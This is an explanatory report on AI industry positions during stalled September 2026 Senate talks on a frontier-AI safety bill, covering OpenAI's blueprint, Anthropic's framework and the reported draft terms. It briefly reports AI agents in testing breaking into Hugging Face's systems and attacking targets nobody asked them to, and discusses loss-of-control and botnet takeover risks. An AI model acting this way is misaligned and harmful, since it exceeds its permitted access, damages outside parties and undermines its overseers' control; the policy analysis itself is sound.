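# AI industry positions on the bipartisan Senate AI safety talks of September 2026

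## What the senators were negotiating

In September 2026, U.S. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a federal bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the leading systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though each bill on the subject defines the term differently. A catastrophic risk is one of mass casualties or comparable damage, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help or a model escaping its developer's control. Congress had passed no law setting safety requirements for frontier models, and some states, notably California, were writing their own.

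By September 10, advocacy groups and the AI developers that such a law would bind were already giving congressional staff comments on an unpublished draft, according to Gold (2026) in the Semafor report *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Four days later, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the draft, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical. By September 29 the talks had reached a standstill, and the senators had introduced no bill.

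The senators had not published the text of their draft. Outsiders know its contents only through press reports, which rely mostly on anonymous sources.

### Three senators and a committee

Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, is the Senate majority leader and largely controls which bills the full Senate votes on. Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and its in-house body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The committee would also have held the bill's markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. The chair decides when to hold a markup and what goes on the agenda.

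Klobuchar, from Minnesota, was the top Democrat in the negotiations. The committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, commented on the legislation but was not one of the three negotiators, so a deal that satisfied Klobuchar would not automatically win the support of the committee's other Democrats.

Cruz's record made him a slightly surprising partner in this. In late 2024, shortly before becoming chair, he was among a few Republicans holding up AI measures that colleagues wanted to attach to must-pass legislation. One of them would have given a legal footing to the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI. Industry supported these bills, but Cruz saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). The following summer, he and Senator Marsha Blackburn,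 a Tennessee Republican, drafted a five-year pause on state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as children's online safety. Blackburn backed out, and the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the whole provision, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The 2026 Senate draft included both new powers for the Commerce Department, which Cruz had resisted in a milder form, and limits on state law, which he had wanted all along.

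### The terms as Reuters reported them

Reuters gave the fullest account of the draft, in two articles by Courtney Rozen. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported most of the terms on September 11. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported the powers of the commerce secretary on September 14. The table lists who described each term to Reuters and what any senator said about it under their own name.

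| Reported term | Anonymous sources | Named senators, as quoted by Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care for AI developers | Two Senate aides (September 11) | Nothing |
| Products designed with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | One Senate aide (September 11) | Cruz: a bill on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats" |
| Government power to block the release of certain unsafe models | A source familiar with the deliberations and one Senate aide (September 11) | Nothing |
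| A role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release | A Senate aide and a lobbyist in the negotiations (September 11) | Nothing |
| No state enforcement of state laws on certain AI risks | Two Senate aides (September 11); a Senate aide and a second lobbyist (September 14) | Nothing |
| Commerce secretary may ask for proof of reasonable steps | A Senate aide and a lobbyist (September 14) | Nothing |
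| Commerce secretary may send government auditors to test products | The same aide and lobbyist (September 14) | Klobuchar: developers should work "with government experts to verify and test models" |

The senators confirmed on the record only that they were working on a bill, that it concerned the most serious risks, and that Klobuchar wanted government experts involved in testing. Accounts of the provisions that mattered most to the companies come from unnamed aides and lobbyists. Thune's spokesperson declined to comment on the negotiations, and Cruz's did not immediately respond to Reuters.

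It is unclear how many people supplied the information in the table. Rozen's descriptions of them overlap, so there could be as few as four or five. Wider coverage adds little confirmation where it repeats Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), for example, took the terms from Rozen's first article and credited it. Two aides agreeing on a provision is still decent evidence that it was in the draft on the day they spoke. It is weaker evidence of the exact wording, and Rozen wrote in both articles that the negotiators were still working on the measure.

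The central term, a duty of care, is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Unlike a list of required tests, it names the outcome to guard against and lets the developer choose the precautions, and an official or a judge decides whether those precautions were good enough. The committee was familiar with the idea. On August 5 it had advanced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require social media platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026). The idea was also contentious, and the House of Representatives had moved its own version of the bill without a duty of care. That omission was a large part of why the House package lacked support in the Senate, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026).

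A duty of care on its own tends to be enforced after something has gone wrong. The powers Rozen described on September 14 would let the commerce secretary act sooner, by asking a developer to show that it was taking reasonable steps and by sending in government auditors to test its products. As reported, these powers were discretionary, and neither article described a rule requiring every frontier model to pass a government test before release.

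The strongest reported term was blocking power, the legal authority for the government to stop or delay a release. It would apply to "certain" models that the government deemed unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The reported terms suggest a sequence in which a developer designs its model to guard against catastrophic risks, the commerce secretary asks for proof or sends auditors, the government decides whether to block the model, and a court hears any objection from the company. This order is an inference. Reuters reported the terms, but no source described how one would lead to the next.

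The last major term was preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law. The reported version was partial and would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks posed by AI models. One aide gave the example of a bad actor using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. By that description, state laws on other subjects, such as employers' use of AI in firing decisions, would stay in force. By September 14, a lobbyist and an aide were saying the preemption clause was in the same part of the measure as the provisions on federal courts, which hints that the negotiators treated the two as a package.

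Neither article mentions fines, criminal penalties or a right for injured people to sue, so it is unclear whether the Senate draft included any penalties. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, had just posted a five-step plan that included liability and criminal penalties for AI companies, along with a new federal agency.

### What the negotiators had not settled

The largest open question was how much power the government would hold. Rozen wrote on both dates that the exact structure of that power was still under discussion, and the reported terms could describe quite different laws. An official might be able to order a company to hold back a model, leaving the company to sue to get the order lifted, or the government might have to persuade a judge before it could block the release. Rozen's remark that companies could challenge "that decision" suggests the first, but her description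 of courts becoming involved when the government "wants to" block a release leaves room for the second.

The reports also differ on which part of the government would act. Rozen wrote that the commerce secretary would be able to demand proof and send auditors, but attributed the blocking power only to "the U.S. government". Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of reporting by the political news outlet Punchbowl, connects that power to the Commerce Department. It lists an "ongoing injunction power" for the department among Anthropic's objections. An injunction is an order that forbids or requires an act, and normally a court issues it, so the phrase leaves unclear whether a judge would have to approve the order first. The Newsquawk item is also a second-hand summary of anonymous sources, so it deserves less weight than the Reuters articles.

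Who would run the safety tests was also in dispute, and Stan called this the main fight over the bill. Klobuchar spoke of "government experts" without saying which ones. Cantwell wrote on X that meaningful legislation would require the most powerful models to undergo testing by scientists at the national laboratories, most of which belong to the Energy Department, not Commerce. Her proposal was also firmer than the reported draft, because a testing requirement leaves officials less discretion than a power to send auditors does.

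Reuters could not immediately determine what would count as a "reasonable" precaution, so it was unclear how demanding the duty of care would be. Under a loose standard, a developer might comply by following the safety policy it had already written for itself, while a strict standard could require precautions that no company was yet taking.

The range of risks was also uncertain, and the senators' public statements about it differed somewhat. Cruz wrote on X that the bill he was preparing with the other two would deal with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar said her aim was oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", without listing them. Cantwell's test would cover sophisticated cyberattacks as well as weapons. Thune told reporters on September 14 that Congress could put guardrails around "more consequential threats" without hurting the country's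 position in the AI race, but he did not say then which threats he would include.

Cruz's wording is the narrowest of these, and narrower than some of the reporting suggests. Rozen's second article opens with a requirement that companies show they are taking precautions to keep their tools "from causing harm", which by itself could describe a general product safety law. Taken literally, Cruz's phrase would leave out the events that had most alarmed Congress that summer, in which AI agents departed from their instructions and broke into outside computer systems. He may have been giving examples, or describing the part of the bill he cared about most, but he was the chair and chose to describe the bill publicly in those terms.

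The choice would also affect state laws. If the preemption clause covered the same risks as the duty of care, a bill limited to biological and nuclear threats would require less of developers and override fewer state laws. If the clause and the duty covered different risks, Congress could override state rules on a risk that the federal duty did not cover. Reuters did not report whether the two covered the same risks.

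### From the cancelled markup to the standstill

Cruz had been planning a markup of AI bills since at least June, when he told Politico that it was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law" and that his choice of bills would depend on what both parties could agree on. Duball wrote that Cruz was reportedly aiming for July 29, but that nothing was on the official schedule as of July 21. The most prominent AI package at that point was a separate one from Blackburn, which combined children's online safety with copyright and preemption. According to Stan, Cruz cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. Neither Duball nor Stan reported that the text Cruz was negotiating with Klobuchar and Thune was on the agenda for that markup, so the cancellation suggests a crowded committee calendar more than trouble with the Senate draft.

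Public attention changed in early September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Semafor and Reuters both quoted his statement that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The day after his announcement, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

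The bill's text was probably under way before Coxon resigned, since it was advanced enough by September 10 for companies and advocates to be commenting on a draft. Gold, who reported this in Semafor that day, described the bill as already "in-the-works" and Coxon's warnings as a jolt to lawmakers. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited Semafor's sources for a stronger claim than Semafor's own report made, that the resignation had largely motivated the senators.

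The talks were at their high point when that report came out. Gold's unnamed sources called the bill the only viable option for AI safety legislation before 2027 and said the senators might introduce it as early as the following week. Klobuchar said on the record that it was clear Congress needed "to act now and not wait", but gave no date.

About a day after the report of momentum, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that disputes over how far the legislation should go pointed to "a rocky road ahead". Cantwell had already posted her concerns on X on September 9, before that earlier report came out. Gold still considered the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. Rozen's first article on the terms, published the same day as Gold's, noted that the House planned to be in session for only one week, and the Senate for three,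 before the midterm elections on November 3.

On September 14 Gold and Wu wrote that the talks could still advance that week. Two days later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for any action before the midterms "essentially shut". They quoted John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with his own bill for a company-controlled "kill switch", who thought an AI bill was impossible before the election and probably after it. Lau and colleagues note that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills during the month. Neither bill came from the three negotiators, who had not introduced one.

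The standstill became public on September 29, the day President Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, adding that he was frustrated. Any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

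## OpenAI's support for the talks

Gold and Wu wrote on September 14 that OpenAI "remains most supportive of bipartisan Senate Commerce Committee talks", while the sceptics feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Their description of OpenAI is the clearest public evidence of where the company stood. It ranks OpenAI ahead of other companies in its support for the talks, but it does not mean that OpenAI endorsed the unpublished Senate draft. OpenAI could also have ranked first because the other companies were unenthusiastic.

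OpenAI's own statements are vaguer. On July 15, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that Senate and House leaders were putting serious effort into frontier safety proposals and that OpenAI had had "constructive conversations" with many of them. On September 9, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Neither post mentions the Senate draft or any of the three senators.

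The company was more specific about a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act. Lehane told a roundtable with lawmakers on September 15 that OpenAI supported the bill's requirement for independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS News called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, though the company had proposed such a mandate in June. OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill. Another part would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. OpenAI's support for the audits, as reported by CBS News, does not show that it accepted the emergency orders.

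### The June blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, is the fullest account of what the company wanted from Congress. It builds on three state measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Broadly, all three require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the Illinois measure adds independent audits. OpenAI wanted Congress to make these shared requirements national law and then override state laws on the same risks, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

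Under the blueprint, a frontier developer would have to test its models for severe risks, such as loss of human control or help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and explain how it was managing any remaining risk. It would also have to publish its safety plans, report serious incidents, guard unreleased models against theft and protect whistleblowers. Every year it would pay an outside auditor to check that it was following the law and its own safety plans. Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", though OpenAI did not say whether that meant fines or something else. The law would not give developers blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

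Government testing would come in stages. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by CAISI before public release. CAISI would test what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and publish CAISI's findings and its own response. CAISI could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

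OpenAI also proposed periodic checks that would not depend on a model release. Organisations certified by CAISI would examine the largest developers, including models used only internally. The examiners' first priority would be to assess progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. OpenAI called this potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

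Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the blueprint to the Capitol on June 3. Semafor reported that he met House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Bernie Sanders, and planned to meet Cantwell. The day before, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for a 30-day review. Altman told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile the order with OpenAI's recommendations, including mandatory review. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his message as a request to fund testing at the Commerce Department and reject pre-release approvals. Both descriptions fit the blueprint, which would require companies to undergo testing but not to act on the results.

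### Whether the blueprint could work

The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) went through OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision and asked what each would need to work. She concluded that the blueprint reads like a list of obligations, but the most important ones rely on evaluation methods and institutions that do not yet exist.

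Researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, two of the blueprint's four central risks. Even for cyber and biological capabilities, Khan wrote, there are no agreed evaluation methods. There is also no real pool of auditors qualified to examine a frontier developer. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods later, with help from the companies it would measure. Until then, a duty to track such risks would bind nobody. Khan found the same problem in the definitions, because OpenAI did not define "severe risk" even though its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all use some version of the idea. She pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, for which the government still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident four years later.

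OpenAI had partly anticipated this by proposing to phase in CAISI's duties and make evaluations mandatory only when the agency was ready. The lack of methods is also a problem for any law that relies on testing, including one that lets the government block a model. Khan's argument about the order of events is harder to answer. Congress can override state laws with one vote, but the federal tests and auditors would take years to set up, so for a time developers might face no working state or federal rules. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either legally in force or already operating.

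Khan also questioned how mandatory the evaluation would be in practice. She argued that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is closer to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule attached, and that the deadline would weaken it further because developers could release unchecked models when CAISI had too much work. She suggested that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead. She accepted that there was a legitimate reason not to let a single government censor block a company's release. She thought disclosure backed by liability was workable for most of the framework, but not for the worst cases, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe.

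One weakness of the audits is that the developer would choose and pay its auditor. Another is that the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan was good. Khan thought the government might do the assessments itself, faster and more independently than a new private industry could, since there are only about five frontier developers.

Some people who worry about AI risk were more positive. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the blueprint far exceeded his expectations, though he thought OpenAI was not being fully open about the scale of the problem and that the details of implementation would matter a lot.

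### What OpenAI asked for in September

By late July, OpenAI was speaking less firmly. Altman visited Washington again on July 29, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) compiled his comments to Bloomberg and Politico reporters. He supported federal legislation and was "certainly" in favour of guardrails on AI and cybersecurity, but said he had not discussed specific proposals with lawmakers. He also did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting of frontier models, though OpenAI had proposed mandatory evaluations eight weeks earlier. He may have understood "vetting" to mean government approval, which would make the two positions consistent.

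Lehane's post of September 9 was much firmer. He called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, meaning rules that apply to a model based on what it can do. The rules would cover only the few well-resourced companies building the most capable systems and would exempt startups. He referred readers to the June blueprint for most of the details but added to it in several places.

| Subject | June blueprint | September 9 post |
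|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI evaluates the most capable models before release but cannot block them | Common testing requirements; nothing on whether the government could block a release |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audits, plus periodic technical assessments by certified organisations | Independent assessment, preferably under federal rules |
| Incident reporting | Critical incidents involving deployed models | Also prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development or evaluation |
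| Monitoring | One of the topics for outside assessors | A duty to monitor models for misaligned behaviour and to show that safeguards work |
| Slowing down | CAISI informs policymakers' decisions about the pace of development | Governments set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop |
| Penalties and liability | Enforceable consequences and no blanket protection from liability | Nothing |

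Lehane did not ask Congress for mandatory evaluation gates before deployment, although the press article *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed them among the things OpenAI wanted. His post mentions such a gate only as a safeguard that OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before employees could use it more widely. The difference matters because a gate required by law could stop a release, and in June OpenAI had wanted developers to keep making release decisions.

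The same day, OpenAI emailed several congressional offices and urged them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl report that LaCasse cited. Lehane's post also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them. By Stanciuc's account, Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed two of the four the day before the post appeared.

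OpenAI supported the Senate talks even though it had opposed giving CAISI the power to block a release in its published position, and the Senate draft reportedly included blocking power. The company may have changed its mind, as the new language about slowing or stopping development suggests. It may instead have been willing to accept the power because companies could challenge it in court and because the draft also included limits on state laws, which OpenAI had wanted since June. Or it may have backed the talks hoping to negotiate a weaker version of the power. The second explanation seems the most likely, but that is a guess, and nothing in Lehane's posts rules out the other two.

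### The case for acting before Congress adjourned

Lehane asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and wanted Congress to legislate before it adjourned. If Congress did nothing, he reasoned, frontier developers would go on managing the gravest risks largely by their own rules, as he conceded they were doing in September, while their models kept improving. He wrote that AI agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and that AI was speeding up parts of the research behind the next generation of models. A law passed a year later would therefore have to deal with more capable systems, and the agency responsible for testing them might not have started hiring. A modest law in 2026 would at least get that work started, and Congress could tighten the law later. Khan's criticism supports this part of the argument, because if testing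 methods take years to develop, there is good reason to start funding them early.

The political calendar also supported his case. Gold's sources had said the Senate bill was the only one with a chance before 2027, and any bill still pending when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat working on a House proposal, had made a similar argument in June, telling Semafor that she did not want Congress to leave the rules to "a couple of powerful private companies" by failing to act.

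The weak point is the assumption that Congress could easily fix a flawed first law. That is plausible for the details of a reporting rule, but less so for preemption or the basic design of a new agency. Khan called those the hardest parts to revisit once they become law. She also warned that a company that presents a complete proposal and demands urgency encourages lawmakers to adopt it unchanged.

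A group could want urgent action without supporting whatever the three senators might agree on. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They also wanted a strong response from the Senate, but they set a minimum for it: the government would have to write binding safety standards itself, and Congress should not give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. Lehane's test, that a law should materially raise the safety bar, is also a kind of minimum. He did not say which proposals would pass it, which made it easy for OpenAI to support the talks while their outcome was open.

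Lehane also had little time. When a reporter asked in June whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year, Cantwell replied, "It's June." A week after Lehane's post, Everett and Gold all but ruled out action before the midterms. Lehane did not say which adjournment he meant, though, so he may have been satisfied with action in the lame duck session. Even so, a company takes little risk in calling for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon, so the call alone is weak evidence of how much regulation OpenAI would accept.

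### Self-interest and the Hugging Face breach

Critics had reasons to suspect that OpenAI wanted one lenient national rule. Stanciuc wrote that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Khan observed that the blueprint defines safety as the prevention of catastrophes, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the subjects of most AI regulation so far. She thought this choice was defensible but also convenient, because it shifts the burden from developers to the government. She also read a passage about letting developers share safety information as a request for protection from antitrust law. Existing protections mostly cover narrow facts about cyber threats, and OpenAI wanted them to cover evaluation methods and best practices too.

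OpenAI's record in the states strengthened the suspicion. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune in April that the company was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, while Anthropic backed a rival bill. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that a federal law should contain no blanket protection from liability. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a conditional limit is not blanket protection, but OpenAI's emphasis had clearly shifted. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published between the Fortune report and the blueprint, said that Lehane had turned to the states after the industry's push for "tech-friendly" federal legislation failed.

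OpenAI answered that its proposal would take power away from frontier developers. Lehane wrote in September that public standards and independent verification would replace a system in which these companies largely set their own rules. He also argued that a law aimed at a few large developers would spare their smaller competitors. Khan doubted this, because a startup would face the full cost of audits and evaluations once it caught up with the leaders. OpenAI had moved towards its critics on audits, though. Politico reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "pleasantly surprised" when the company endorsed the Illinois approach, which includes mandatory third-party audits. The endorsement suggests that OpenAI wanted more than the lightest possible rule.

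OpenAI also had its reputation to consider. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an investigation by the end of the month. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened one in September, calling OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour and sending Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. In reply to both senators, a spokesperson called the incident a warning about increasingly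 capable AI and said OpenAI had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Neither of those news reports quotes anyone accusing OpenAI of trying to repair its reputation by lobbying for a law. The case for that interpretation rests on timing and content. Hawley's letter, Lehane's post and the email to congressional offices all have the same date. Two of the post's additions, the duties to monitor models and to notify any organisation a model has broken into, fit what happened at Hugging Face, which Lehane never named. In June OpenAI had proposed incident reports only for deployed models, which might not have covered a break-in during a test.

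But OpenAI had asked for mandatory testing and audits in June, before the breach. The breach can help explain the new items and perhaps the urgency, but not why the company wanted a federal law. Lehane gave a different reason, the recent jump in what AI models could do, for supporting state bills that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. The two explanations overlap, since the breach was itself a sign of the models' new abilities.

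## Anthropic's scepticism and its demand for stronger rules

Anthropic wanted a federal law too. In June it had asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models, a power that OpenAI's blueprint did not give it. Yet Gold and Wu listed Anthropic among the sceptics of the Senate talks. The reporting points to two reasons. The Senate draft seems to have required less of developers than Anthropic wanted, particularly on testing and disclosure. It may also have given the Commerce Department a kind of power that Anthropic wanted no official to hold. Only one anonymously sourced report supports the second reason directly.

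### The June framework

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the business news site Quartz, the proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A university laboratory or small startup would therefore be exempt even if it trained a very large model.

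The framework covers four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Developers would have to test their models for these risks, publish summaries of the results and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them. They would also have to protect their training infrastructure and their models' weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties tied to their global annual revenue, with higher penalties for repeated violations. The government could legally block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk.

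Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential but can kill many people when they fail, and wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". This went further than Anthropic's position nine months earlier, when it endorsed California's SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law. The company said then that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI development would continue whether or not Washington reached agreement.

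Under the framework, a federal law should preempt state rules only if it was at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. Lehane, by contrast, had argued for acting first and improving the law later.

### Where the Senate draft fell short

The largest gap was probably over testing, which Anthropic wanted to be mandatory. Kight (2026) interviewed Thune, the majority leader, on September 23 and reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that his bill would let companies opt into testing before release. Thune was describing a bill that he and Klobuchar had introduced in past years and not yet reintroduced, so it may differ from the draft that Rozen's sources described. But Rozen did not report that the draft required testing for every frontier model either.

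Reuters also reported no penalties, while Anthropic wanted fines large enough to matter to a company of its size. Cruz spoke publicly of biological and nuclear threats, which would cover only one of Anthropic's four risks. These differences fit the complaint that the talks might let the industry police itself. Linking that complaint to any particular term is an inference, because Gold and Wu attributed it to Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups together and quoted none of them.

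Amodei's public demands grew while the senators were negotiating. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because, during the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

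Amodei's first remedy was to place outside evaluators inside each frontier developer. With continuing access much like an employee's, they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. The government auditors in the Senate draft, as Reuters described it, would have had the narrower job of testing products when the commerce secretary chose to send them.

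Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, which the Senate draft, as reported, would not have provided.

Thune told Kight that Amodei had called him before publishing his latest warning, and that they discussed Thune's bill and AI safety in general. Kight did not report what Amodei said about the bill.

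### Punchbowl's account of the hold-up

Punchbowl, as summarised by Newsquawk, gives the most specific account of Anthropic's objections. Punchbowl's sources said the three senators were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company had pushed for mandatory public disclosure of the risks from its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

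Punchbowl's report most likely appeared in late October, over three weeks after Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the standstill, and this timing affects what it can explain. Newsquawk's summary is undated, but the headlines beside it come from around October 23 and include third-quarter company results and news of loans that Tesla had agreed in September. An earlier date is possible because websites often refresh the headlines around an older item.

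If the October date is right, Punchbowl's anonymous sources may have been explaining the September standstill in hindsight or describing a second attempt at a deal. The summary fits either reading and includes no response from Anthropic to the sources' claims.

Anthropic was probably one obstacle among several. Thune told Kight that the Democrats' two main sticking points were mandatory testing before release and Cantwell's wish to give the Commerce Department authority to write AI rules. In mid-October Politico also pointed to Cantwell and safety groups as obstacles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anyone close to the negotiations would also have had some reason to blame a company rather than the senators.

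The disclosure demand makes sense. The terms Reuters reported would have made developers answer to the commerce secretary and did not mention informing the public. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their laws on some of the same risks. If those laws included the state rules on publishing safety plans, a federal law with no disclosure duty could have left the public knowing less than before.

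The demand also suited Anthropic, which was already publishing reports on the risks of its models. A legal duty to publish would therefore have changed relatively little for it, while binding competitors that published less. Amodei has been open about wanting this effect, which he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices put pressure on the others to match them.

### A court before the block or after it

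Anthropic asked for both disclosure and a blocking power in June, so its position does not fit Newsquawk's account of the dispute as a choice between disclosure, which industry prefers, and a regulator with a standing power to intervene. Anthropic's objection is easier to understand as one about who would use the power and what they would have to prove first.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained the company's position in October in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. He wanted the court to act quickly in an emergency, but also called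 the power to halt a model "substantial" and wanted protection against its abuse.

The senators had not settled whether a judge would have to approve a block in advance. Anthropic wanted Commerce to have to go to court first, which would leave a dangerous model running while the court deliberated. If Commerce could issue the order itself, court delays would instead keep a safe model off the market when it had been blocked by mistake.

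The word "ongoing" could also mean an order with no end date, or an authority to issue new orders without proving a new case each time. On any of these readings, a company could support a court-ordered block and oppose the Senate version without contradicting itself.

Anthropic's position narrowed in its details. Quartz's account of the June framework describes a government authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, but does not mention a court or a requirement that the danger be imminent. The bill Anthropic was circulating by the autumn included both. Anthropic may have left these details open in June and filled them in later, but the additions made the power harder to use.

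### The company's disputes with the government

Officials had recently acted against Anthropic without a court's approval. A July report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, covered two separate disputes, according to a summary by the government technology news site MeriTalk.

One dispute was with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the technology was not reliable enough. President Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. By the end of July a federal judge in California had issued a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues, but a federal appeals court in Washington had declined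 to halt the Pentagon's restrictions.

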